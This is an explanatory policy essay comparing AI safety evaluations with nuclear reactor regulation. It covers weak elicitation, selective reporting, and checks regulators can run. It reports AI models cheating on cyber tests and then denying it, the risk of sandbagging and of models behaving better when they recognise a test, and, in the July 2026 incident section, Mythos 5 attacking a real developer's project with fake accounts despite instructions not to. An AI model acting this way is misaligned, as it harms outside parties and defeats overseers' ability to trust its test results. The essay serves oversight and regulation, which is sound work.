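Congress has not passed a comparable law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September 2026 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. By 4 December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

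Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to reactor certification, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Under the bill, independent organizations would evaluate the models, whereas the NRC's own staff reviewed the ESBWR. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and set standards that models must meet, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator could stop a dangerous model without ever having defined what a developer must show to establish that a model is safe.

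The FRONTIER Act could change how the law treats false statements. If developers had to file their evidence with a federal agency, a deliberate lie in it would fall under 18 U.S.C. 1001, and the company could be fined and individual employees imprisoned.

For now, the three state laws mainly require publication. The EU requires submission and penalizes incomplete answers, but it lets developers release a model while officials are still reading. California may go further. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps toward mandatory standards. Such standards would let officials judge a company against something other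 than its own framework. They would bring California close to certification only if developers also had to show that they met the standards before releasing a model.

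## How AI safety evidence can be wrong without the regulator noticing

Much of the evidence that AI developers publish or submit comes from tests that they design, run and write up themselves. A report's conclusion can be wrong even if every number in it is accurate. Following a single claim from the test to the sentence a regulator reads can show how this happens.

### A small safety case

A developer might want to show that its model cannot give serious help with a cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models, published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024. In the accompanying paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans and colleagues (2024) start from the attacks that would do serious harm, choose test tasks to represent them, specify how to run the tests, and connect the results to the claim.

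The developer in the earlier examples has 100 cyberattack tasks and has promised to hold back any model that completes more than 10. Its safety case might run as follows:

1. A model that completes 10 or fewer of these tasks cannot give an attacker serious help.
2. The tasks work properly, so a model that fails one lacks the skill.
3. The testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could.
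4. The model did not hold back because it recognized a test.
5. The released model is the same as the tested one.
6. The report includes every relevant result.
7. The model completed 5 of the 100 tasks.

The regulator may read only that the model completed 5 of 100 tasks, below the limit of 10, and that it therefore poses no serious cyber risk. That conclusion depends on all seven statements, but the regulator would have evidence for only the last.

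Critics fault safety cases because the people who write them usually know which conclusion they want. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft and its crew of 14, found that BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open in the safety case it wrote. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. For AI, Ryan Greenblatt argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that companies in a hurry would probably not produce convincing safety cases. These are good reasons to distrust a finished case, but a list like the one above at least gives a reviewer specific questions to ask.

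The claim in this example is no longer plausible for the strongest models. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks) that AISI had built, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). The developer of such a model must instead argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, or that the model will not attack anyone on its own initiative. Inability arguments are still useful for weaker models and for other dangers.

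### Weak elicitation

A low score shows only what the testers managed to get out of the model, which depends partly on whether they gave it suitable tools, clear instructions, enough attempts and enough computing time. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5 percent of attempts. A single attempt will probably fail, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once.

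When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it used "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. For the harder tasks, it averaged five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. A developer could stop each run after 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of AISI's limit, and still truthfully report that it had used expert-level tasks. AISI has found that raising token limits changes both the measured ability of AI agents and how fast they appear to be improving.

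Even careful testers can understate a risk if their test runs end too early. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through simulated hacking exercises to see whether they would attack people outside the exercise. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs hit the limit on how much text the model can handle and ended early. It tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 8 percent of runs. In an appendix, the researchers explained the early endings and said the rates could have been higher in longer runs. A regulator who saw only the 8 percent figure would not know that most of the runs had ended early.

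### Tasks that do not measure the skill

In July 2026 AISI reported that it had caught all five of the models it examined cheating in cyber tests. Most of them did not admit it when questioned, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Cheating tends to raise a score, so in an inability case the resulting error is conservative. But if the developer discounts the suspicious passes, someone has to decide which ones to remove, and each removal brings the score closer to the answer the developer wants. An engineer who drops two apparently faulty sensors from a dryer benchmark makes the same kind of decision.

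Faulty tasks have the opposite effect, lowering a model's score. In a test that AISI ran in July 2026, the instructions for some challenges prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) explained. A model that obeyed these instructions would fail no matter how skilled it was. If 20 of the developer's 100 tasks had this fault and the model completed 9 of the others, the developer would report a score of 9 percent. But the model's score on the 80 valid tasks would be 11 percent, which is over the limit.

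The tasks may also be too narrow. AISI cautioned that even expert capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across several machines. It therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours.

Tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model may show how a different set of tasks can reveal differences between models. In its June 2026 system card, the developer's published report on a new model, Anthropic described Mythos 5's behavior in alignment tests as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8. In the simulated exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues ran later, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs, against 8 percent for Opus 4.8. This does not prove the card wrong, since the two sets of tests measured different things, and the shortened runs make the size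 of the gap uncertain. But nobody could have learned from the card's comparison that the two models behaved so differently on one type of task.

### Results missing from the report

Test scores vary by chance, so a developer can improve its result by repeating the test and choosing which run to publish. Suppose a model has a 12 percent chance of completing each of the 100 tasks. It will score 10 or less about one time in three. If the developer runs the whole test five times and reports the lowest score, the chance of a pass rises to

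1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 0.87

The published score would still be genuine.

Anthropic has corrected milder mismatches between its own reports and the work they describe. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Mythos Preview, described a red-teaming exercise in which people attacked the company's monitoring system to find its weaknesses. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the exercise had covered one key component, not the full system. In June, it corrected its Mythos 5 system card, which had described a change in how it graded one benchmark, although the published scores came from runs without that change.

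A larger gap appeared that summer. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cyber tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company noticed the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organization. It then searched 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no further incidents as serious.

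None of this suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and the mistakes are public only because the company published them. But a regulator reading the original versions could not have detected them. Someone had to compare the description with the runs to find the grading error, and the fourth incident came to light because outsiders were about to see the records.

### The tested version and the released version

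Developers keep training a model after testing begins, and a later checkpoint, or saved version, can behave differently under the same name. In AISI's first test, Mythos Preview completed a cyber range called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint, tested a month later, completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is harder to dismiss because no model had completed it before. An accurate report on the earlier, April version would have been out of date within weeks.

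Outside testers who wait for the final version of a model may delay its release or finish too late to affect it. If they start early, they test a version the public will never use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is based partly on tests of a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5.

Sometimes the outside test does not take place before release. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. In exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 percent of runs, compared with 60 percent for Mythos 5. This was an improvement, but an update that can lower a rate this much might also raise one.

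Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two configurations of one underlying model, and Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards against cyber misuse. Testers often turn the safeguards off to see what the model itself can do, but the results may then overstate the danger of the product. Tests with the safeguards on are weak evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model.

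### What happened in the July 2026 test

Statement 4 in the safety case, that the model did not hold back because it recognized a test, is the hardest to check. Evidence on it comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026, AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. AISI gave the models internet access so that they would have the tools an attacker would have, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

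In 10 of the runs, models had acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise. XenoSpectrum counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software developer's project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer never accepted the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

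The conditions were unusual in that the safeguards were off, and AISI acknowledged that the faulty challenges had pushed the models toward more transgressive solutions, Cyber Daily reported. The faults may partly explain why Mythos 5 looked beyond the challenge, but they do not justify attacking a stranger.

AISI then reconstructed the worst run in a simulation. During long tasks, a model continues from a summary of its earlier work. Järviniemi and colleagues added to that summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the software developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

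Someone who had tested Mythos 5 by asking it questions would therefore have concluded, correctly, that it understood the limits of its task. But that understanding did not predict what the model would do.

### Two readings of the improvement

Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behavior was. Each gave a model a hacking challenge with a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. They recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, if it did not, what reasons it gave for stopping.

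| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
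| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training, which aims to make models act as intended and respect the limits of a task, may have contributed. AISI could not confirm this because the newer models were also far more likely to write in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs.

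Some simple algebra shows what is at stake. Let a be the share of runs in which a model recognizes the test, and u the rate at which it attacks when it does not. If it never attacks when it recognizes the test, the rate that testers observe is

observed rate = (1 − a) × u

If Mythos 5.1 recognized the test in 95 percent of runs, its observed rate of 0.3 percent would imply a rate of 6 percent in situations it took to be real. Recognition could explain the whole improvement, with u still at about 60 percent, only if Mythos 5.1 recognized the test in 99.5 percent of runs. That is unlikely, so some of the improvement is probably real, but the published results do not show how much.

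Measuring a is also difficult. Mythos 5 mentioned an alignment test in 2 percent of runs, but it identified one in 45 percent when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may often have been able to tell without writing it down. If a model's reasoning does not mention a test, a regulator still can't assume that the model was unaware of one.

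The reasons in the table somewhat favor Anthropic's reading. Mythos 5 mostly stopped because something blocked it, while its successors mostly stopped because they judged the attack harmful or out of scope. But a model that behaved well only because it was being tested would give the same reasons. The reasons are more useful for interpreting GPT-5.5's score, which was a perfect zero like Opus 5.5's. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so its zero may reflect a lack of opportunity or skill, and it might attack if the task were easier.

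Recognizing a simulation does not always make a model behave better. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, yet it attacked in 32 percent. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. It also attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, so newer models do not reliably do better. Järviniemi and colleagues recommended taking bad behavior seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, partly because Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of a simulation.

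Even without evaluation awareness, a test can find no attacks from a model that sometimes attacks. If Opus 5.5 had a 1 percent chance of attacking in each run, it would complete 300 independent runs without an attack about 5 percent of the time. The runs were not fully independent, because each scenario appeared three times. If the sample is instead counted as 100 scenarios, the test would miss an attack rate of about 3 percent equally often, and this estimate applies only to scenarios of this kind. AISI gave similar warnings about its tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, because it could not rule out evaluation awareness or problems outside its limited set of scenarios.

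The blogger thezvi objected more broadly in *Claude Mythos* that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would appear well aligned whether or not it was, so Anthropic's report of its good behavior reveals little about how deep its alignment goes. This objection is stronger against tests that find no bad behavior. It probably goes too far as a criticism of testing in general, since Mythos 5 was also very capable and AISI's tests still caught it behaving badly.

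The inability case could be wrong if a model recognizes a test of its skills and underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer's 5 out of 100 would then understate the model's skill. Test environments can contain clues that they are tests. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its isolated test systems had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this.

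### Comparison with the steam dryer

Like the coarse mesh in GEH's acoustic model, weak elicitation can produce a figure that is too low, and the summary may still look complete. GEH's reviewers could check the mesh against the six-element rule, but AI testers have no similar rule for how much elicitation effort is enough. They can increase the computing budget and see whether the score levels off, but better tools might raise it again.

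The narrow test set is like GEH's benchmark at Quad Cities, which NRC staff wanted supplemented with a second one from Susquehanna. Similarly, Anthropic and AISI both tested Mythos 5, and the model looked much worse in AISI's scenarios than in Anthropic's tests.

The bias correction has no good AI counterpart. GEH could calculate its correction from measurements on a working dryer. To do the same, an AI developer would need to compare its test scores with what attackers actually achieve using the released model, and attackers do not report their results. The best available substitute is a more thorough test. In the earlier example, the model completed 5 tasks with basic tools and 30 with better ones. Using the dryer formula, the error is

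(30 − 5) / 5 = 5

or an underprediction of 500 percent. Even that correction may be too small, because the 30 is itself only the most that the testers have managed so far.

The comparison fails more seriously in three places. Steam obeys the same physical laws in every reactor, so engineers have a reason to expect a method that works on one dryer to work, with some error, on another. No comparable theory connects a model's score on 100 tasks with what it will do on the next one. The dryer also had a fatigue limit based on tests of metal, and the NRC could set its required margin relative to that limit. The AI developer's limit of 10 tasks is a judgment about where serious help begins. Lowering it to 5 would be more cautious, but nobody could say how much safety that would add.

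Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Sensors on a steam dryer can fail or be in the wrong place, but the dryer does not vibrate less because it is being measured. Some of the evidence about why an AI model acted as it did is also text that the model itself wrote. Järviniemi and colleagues listed this among their study's limitations, since they had no clear way to verify the models' reasoning or answers.

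One advantage of AI testing over dryer testing is that it is easier to repeat and vary. AISI could put a model through 100 scenarios several times each and change one detail at a time to see what mattered, but GEH could not build 100 ESBWRs to test its dryer the same way.

### The case for developer-run tests

Despite these faults, there are good reasons to let developers keep testing their own models. A developer can test dozens of versions during training, while a regulator may see only one, shortly before release. The developer's staff also know how to get the best performance out of their model and can look up how they trained it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that training had rewarded Mythos 5 for reasoning its way to whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they didn't have enough information about its training to establish this. Few outsiders could have searched 481 million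 transcripts, and a regulator would have needed the company's permission or a legal power to search them.

Tests built by independent partners or run by government also go wrong. Anthropic found four incidents in evaluations built by an outside partner, where a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet although its instructions described a simulation without internet access. AISI's government-run test in July had faulty challenges and too little control over what the models could reach. Both organizations published what had happened.

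Speed also matters. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 during that period. A regulator that accepted only its own tests would have had to delay such a release or allow it with less evidence than the developer already had.

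## Checks made by the regulator's own staff

A regulator can judge the quality of a company's tests without repeating all of them. Its staff can ask written questions, inspect the raw records and models, inspect the company's quality procedures, run their own analysis, or measure the product while it operates. Each of these checks needs more access than the one before. With the ESBWR, NRC staff used such checks to find the errors before anyone had built the reactor. At San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, the NRC found a comparable modeling error only after the equipment had failed.

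### What the NRC had reviewed at San Onofre

San Onofre's two reactors sent hot water from the core through thin tubes inside steam generators, where it boiled the water outside the tubes. The tubes kept the radioactive water away from the turbine. Southern California Edison, the operator, installed new generators from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2010 and 2011, each with 9,727 tubes. On 31 January 2012 a radiation monitor detected a leak in Unit 3, whose generators had run for only 11 months. The leak was about 75 gallons a day, half of what the license allowed, but Edison shut the reactor down because the leak was growing. Edison later pressure-tested 129 tubes, and eight failed.

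The tubes had vibrated so much that they rubbed against each other. Mitsubishi had used one computer code, FIT-III, to predict how fast steam and water would flow between the tubes, and a second code to predict the resulting vibration. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report No. 99901030/2013-201, Notice of Nonconformance* (2013), Mitsubishi's research center adapted FIT-III in 1992 for tubes arranged in triangles. The adapted code gave the flow speed in the wide gaps between tubes, but the vibration code needed the speed in the narrow gaps. The steam generator designers thought they already had the narrow-gap speed. The same mistake went into generators for five plants, although only San Onofre's became unstable.

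The NRC had not reviewed these calculations. Under a rule called 10 CFR 50.59, an operator can change its plant without the agency's approval if its own written evaluation shows that the change meets certain criteria. Edison concluded that it needed approval only for new tube inspection and repair rules and for a change in the peak pressure expected in the containment after an accident. NRC inspectors reviewed Edison's evaluation for Unit 2 and found no problems, according to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015). Nobody from the agency inspected Mitsubishi's design work or manufacturing. Since 2003 the NRC had mostly relied on operators to supervise their suppliers.

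Edison supervised Mitsubishi, and Edison's staff questioned the FIT-III results several times before accepting the design. Mitsubishi also hired outside consultants but did not rigorously evaluate all their concerns, according to the NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013). Pete Dietrich, Edison's chief nuclear officer, blamed the supplier in T&D World's *SCE* (2013): "They are the experts. SCE was the customer." The NRC cited both companies but did not fine them. Edison had already announced, on 7 June 2013, that it would close the plant permanently.

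Sources disagree about whether a full NRC review would have caught the mistake. The agency's inspector general examined the question in *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014). According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, a former NRC deputy administrator told the inquiry that the agency would not have approved the design. Utility Dive reported a weaker claim, that a review might have discovered the flaw. The weaker claim is easier to defend because Dapas and colleagues found that the NRC's guidance was vague about how closely reviewers should examine vibration in steam generator tubes, so a reviewer who followed it could have missed the problem.

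The NRC (2015) concluded that the 50.59 rule was still appropriate for replacing large components. Its staff pointed out that the rule only determines who must approve a change, and that other rules require the operator to verify the design. That is correct, but when an operator's verification fails, as Edison's did, the NRC may have no other check before the equipment starts running.

### Written questions

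Asking the company questions requires the least access. Staff read the company's report and write down what they doubt or don't understand, and the company answers on the record. This works well for finding honest errors, because a specific question often makes the company's own engineers look again. It can also expose carelessness, for example when a company can't produce a calculation it said it had done.

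After the leak, Edison wanted to restart San Onofre's other reactor, Unit 2. Edison's case depended partly on thin films of fluid between the tubes and their support bars, which were supposed to damp the vibration. NRC inspectors questioned whether the films would do so at low frequencies. Their questions led to new laboratory tests in Canada and Japan, and the results convinced Edison that it had to revise an analysis it had already submitted.

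Direct questions from the regulator make it harder for a company to withhold information, although a dishonest company can still lie. Suppose an AI developer has run its test of 100 cyberattack tasks five times and reported only the lowest score. If the regulator asks for the score of every run, the developer has to disclose the other four, refuse to answer, or lie. A lie in a direct answer is much easier to punish than an omission from a report. However, this check only works if someone at the regulator thinks of the question.

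Article 91 of the EU's AI Act already lets the Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission can fine companies that give false answers. California's SB 53 does not set up a regular exchange of questions and answers between regulators and developers. The attorney general can investigate, but would first need a reason to suspect a violation.

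### Raw records and models

When staff inspect the original data, input files and computer models, they can compare the report with the work behind it. The NRC found the oversized elements this way during the Grand Gulf review. This kind of inspection is probably the best check for careless work, and it makes concealment harder because someone would have to alter many records consistently. It fails if the company withholds records or never made them.

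It can also fail when every record is accurate. An inspector could have examined Mitsubishi's two codes separately without finding the mistake, which was in what one department thought the other's figure meant. AI developers could easily make a similar mistake. Suppose a testing team reports that a model succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts at each task. The team that decides on release has set its limit in terms of tasks completed at least once in ten attempts, and assumes that the 5 percent is that figure. If the attempts are independent, the figure it needs is

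1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

or 40 percent. An inspector would have to ask both teams to define the number.

The volume of AI records is another difficulty. Anthropic found its first three cases of unauthorized access by searching about 141,000 transcripts. If each case was in one transcript, an inspector who read 3,000 of them at random would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the cases. Inspectors therefore need to search the whole collection, which in practice means using AI models to read it. They should choose those models themselves, because a developer's model might share the faults the inspectors are looking for.

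### Quality procedures

An inspection of quality procedures covers how a company trains its staff, checks calculations, controls tests and corrects mistakes. It produces a list of rules the company broke, mostly through carelessness. Neither good nor poor paperwork establishes whether the technical conclusion is correct.

The NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012) reports that Edison's audits found weaknesses in Mitsubishi's design control in 2004 and 2005, and that Edison imposed extra supervision. Edison lifted it in May 2006, after Mitsubishi had improved. By then the misunderstanding over FIT-III was 14 years old, and the improvements had not corrected it.

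The NRC accepted GEH's reports on the fuel racks in 2010, but its 2012 inspection of GEH found that a contractor had not properly validated its fuel-rack software.

Inspectors returned to GEH's site in Wilmington on 2–6 June 2025, as the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy* (2025) describes. They watched a GEH employee pressure-test four assemblies for control rods. The instructions required the employee to examine two welds on each assembly for leaks and to check the water's conductivity afterwards, but the employee did neither. A reviewer who saw only a completed test form might not have discovered these omissions.

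The inspectors also found 186 open reports about parts that did not meet requirements, with no recorded decision on what to do about them. The oldest dated from August 2023. GEH could not find one of the parts in the small sample the inspectors checked. Otherwise, they judged that GEH's procedures complied with the rules, and the employees they interviewed were willing to raise safety concerns. Neither finding concerned steam-dryer analysis. The NRC called this its fourth inspection at the site. The earlier ones were apparently in 2008, 2009 and 2012, which would mean a gap of 13 years before this one.

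Nuclear inspectors can judge a company against 18 quality criteria in federal regulations. AI law has no comparable list, so a government inspector could do little more than check whether a developer had followed its own procedures. A short list would be a reasonable start, and it could require developers to write a test plan in advance, log every run, and record who excluded a result and why. From the log, the regulator could tell whether a developer had, for example, run a test five times and published only one score.

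### Confirmatory analysis

In a confirmatory analysis, the regulator's staff take the design or the model, calculate or test the result themselves, and compare their answer with the company's. A large difference can reveal an error, whatever its cause, but does not show whether anyone knew about it.

Mitsubishi had judged its tubes by a stability ratio:

ratio = flow speed / critical speed

Above the critical speed, vibration can grow rapidly, so the ratio must stay below 1. Mitsubishi's calculated ratios did not exceed 0.5. After the leak, NRC staff built their own model with a different code, ATHOS, and found high flow speeds where the tubes bend. Mitsubishi's own ATHOS model gave speeds about three times those from FIT-III, and other companies' codes gave speeds up to four times as high. If nothing else changed, tripling the speed would raise a ratio of 0.5 to 1.5. (This is only a rough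 guide, since the critical speed also depends on the density of the steam.)

The NRC could have run such a model before Edison installed the generators, and the high speeds would have been a good reason to pause and ask questions. But a second analysis can share the assumptions of the first. Designers had traditionally assumed that the bent tubes were too stiff to become unstable in the direction in which these tubes vibrated. Reviewers who assumed the same could have calculated the speed correctly and still checked for vibration only in other directions. An analysis based on false inputs from the company would also be wrong. In September 2012 the NRC opened a separate investigation into whether Edison had given it complete and accurate information (NRC, 2013).

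AI is better suited to this check than reactors are, because a regulator can run the actual product. Suppose a model completes 5 of the developer's 100 cyberattack tasks. The regulator could repeat those tasks with better tools and more computing power, and then run a set of its own. If the model completed 25 of the original tasks, the developer's elicitation was weak. If it again completed 5 but did much better on the regulator's tasks, the developer's tasks were probably too narrow.

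The cost is manageable. Running each of the 100 tasks five times, at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens per run, would use at most 25 billion tokens, or $250,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. People who can build good tasks and recognize a faulty result are scarcer than money.

Government testers still mostly depend on companies' consent. AISI has no legal right to receive a model, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it. In the United States, CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 that it had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Forbes' *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026). *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that a task force from several agencies would assess the risks to national security. IAPP's *A view from DC* described CAISI's testing as voluntary and said a draft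 bill would formalize CAISI's role.

A voluntary arrangement also leaves it unclear what happens after a bad result. LawAI, a legal research group, criticized the Commerce Department for imposing export controls on Anthropic's Fable model after a report of a vulnerability. It argued that the government had apparently been caught by surprise and had improvised, using powers not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. Whether or not the decision was right, a law that set out the grounds for stopping a release and how to appeal would be fairer to developers and probably faster in an emergency.

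The EU has the clearest legal power. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or to its source code. It can use these powers only if the information it has requested is insufficient to assess compliance, or if it is investigating systemic risks. Article 92 does not provide for routine testing of every model before release.

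### Measurement during operation

Measurements on a working product can reveal the effects of all three kinds of fault, including effects that nobody predicted. But they are the last opportunity to find a fault, and they help only if the sensors measure the right thing. San Onofre's radiation monitor worked as intended, but it measured leakage, so by the time it raised the alarm, more than 100 tubes had significant wear from rubbing against each other.

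Edison then proposed a plan similar to the ESBWR's hold points. It would run Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days, then stop to inspect the tubes. Lower power would reduce the flow speed, and the inspection would show whether wear had continued. The NRC had not decided whether to allow this when Edison closed the plant.

For AI, the equivalent measurements are records of what a model does for real users, reports of misuse, and alarms from monitoring systems. California and the EU require incident reports, but only after something has gone wrong. Neither requires a developer to stop at a set level of use and show its measurements before going further.

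### A staged AI release

A regulator could require such stops. An AI release could follow the ESBWR's cycle of prediction, measurement and correction before each small step up. In the illustrative numbers below, a "session" is one task that a user gives the model.

| Stage | Access | What to measure | What stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Isolated tests | Developer's and regulator's testers | Scores on both sets of tasks; attempts to leave the test system | A score above the limit, or a large unexplained difference between the two testers |
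| 2. Internal use | 100 employees, with restricted network access | Actions beyond the model's permissions; failures of monitoring | Any attempt to attack others or disable monitoring |
| 3. First customers | 10,000 short sessions by vetted organizations | Unauthorized actions; successful attempts to bypass safeguards | Any serious attack, or a rate above the predicted one |
| 4. Wider use | 100,000 longer sessions with more tools | The same rates, compared with stage 3 | A rate that rises with session length or tools |
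| 5. General release | All customers, in further steps | Incident reports and continuous monitoring | An order to restrict or withdraw the model |

The developer would write down its predictions before each stage, and the regulator would have to agree before the next stage began. Otherwise the developer could raise its limits after seeing the results.

Some simple statistics help in choosing the size of the steps. If n independent sessions produce no serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about

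3 / n

with 95 percent confidence. After 10,000 clean sessions, the rate could be 3 in 10,000. The next stage, with 100,000 sessions, could then produce about 30 incidents. Doubling the number of sessions each time would reduce that to about 6. But going from 10,000 sessions to a billion takes 5 tenfold steps or 17 doublings. If each stage lasted three days, the cautious version would take 51 days instead of 15.

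These figures hold only if monitoring catches every incident and later users resemble earlier ones. If monitoring catches half the incidents, the possible rate doubles. Later users will probably differ from earlier ones, because vetted customers are unlikely to attack anyone and a criminal may wait for general release. The early stages therefore reveal more about what the model does on its own initiative than about how people will misuse it.

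The comparison with the dryer also fails because a reactor at 75 percent power puts less load on its dryer than one at full power, while an AI model has all its skills from the first session. A single user could therefore do severe damage at stage 3. Limits on session length, tools and network access would work a little like reduced power, but they depend on the safeguards working. For the worst dangers, the regulator would need good evidence before stage 2. A staged release also can't protect the public once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, because nobody can recall the copies.

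### Government evaluators inside companies

Inspectors who visit once a year see what a company has prepared for them. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, announced an outline of the bill on 19 November 2026 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

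The NRC has long stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and normally keeps at least two at each operating plant. They work there every day, can enter without notice, and see problems while staff are still arguing about them. This helps particularly against careless work, since people find it hard to follow the rules only on inspection days when inspectors are always there. It may also help against concealment, because employees get to know someone outside their own chain of command.

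San Onofre had resident inspectors, and one of them joined the team that investigated the leak. Being at the plant did not help them catch the modeling error, because they could watch Edison run the plant, but Mitsubishi had designed the generators in Japan. Evaluators at an AI company would be better placed, because the same company usually trains, tests and operates the model. They would need to see the test logs and be able to rerun tests, not just attend meetings. They would also need to report directly to the regulator, without the company approving what they wrote.

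### Staff, secrecy and capture

These checks require staff. Five NRC inspectors and three contractors worked for six months examining San Onofre's response to the leak. Dapas and colleagues noted that spending more inspection hours on operators' change evaluations would require a bigger budget or fewer inspections elsewhere. An AI regulator would also have to hire from the companies it oversees, or compete with their salaries.

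Secrecy is a more serious problem for AI than for reactors. A competitor who stole GEH's dryer reports would still have to build a dryer, but a thief who copied a model's weights would have the working product. Companies can therefore reasonably object to sending weights to a government laboratory. Testers could use the developer's computers instead, but the company would then control the equipment and could, in principle, give them a different model. Recording a digital fingerprint of the weights at the time of the test and checking it at release would make such a substitution easier to detect.

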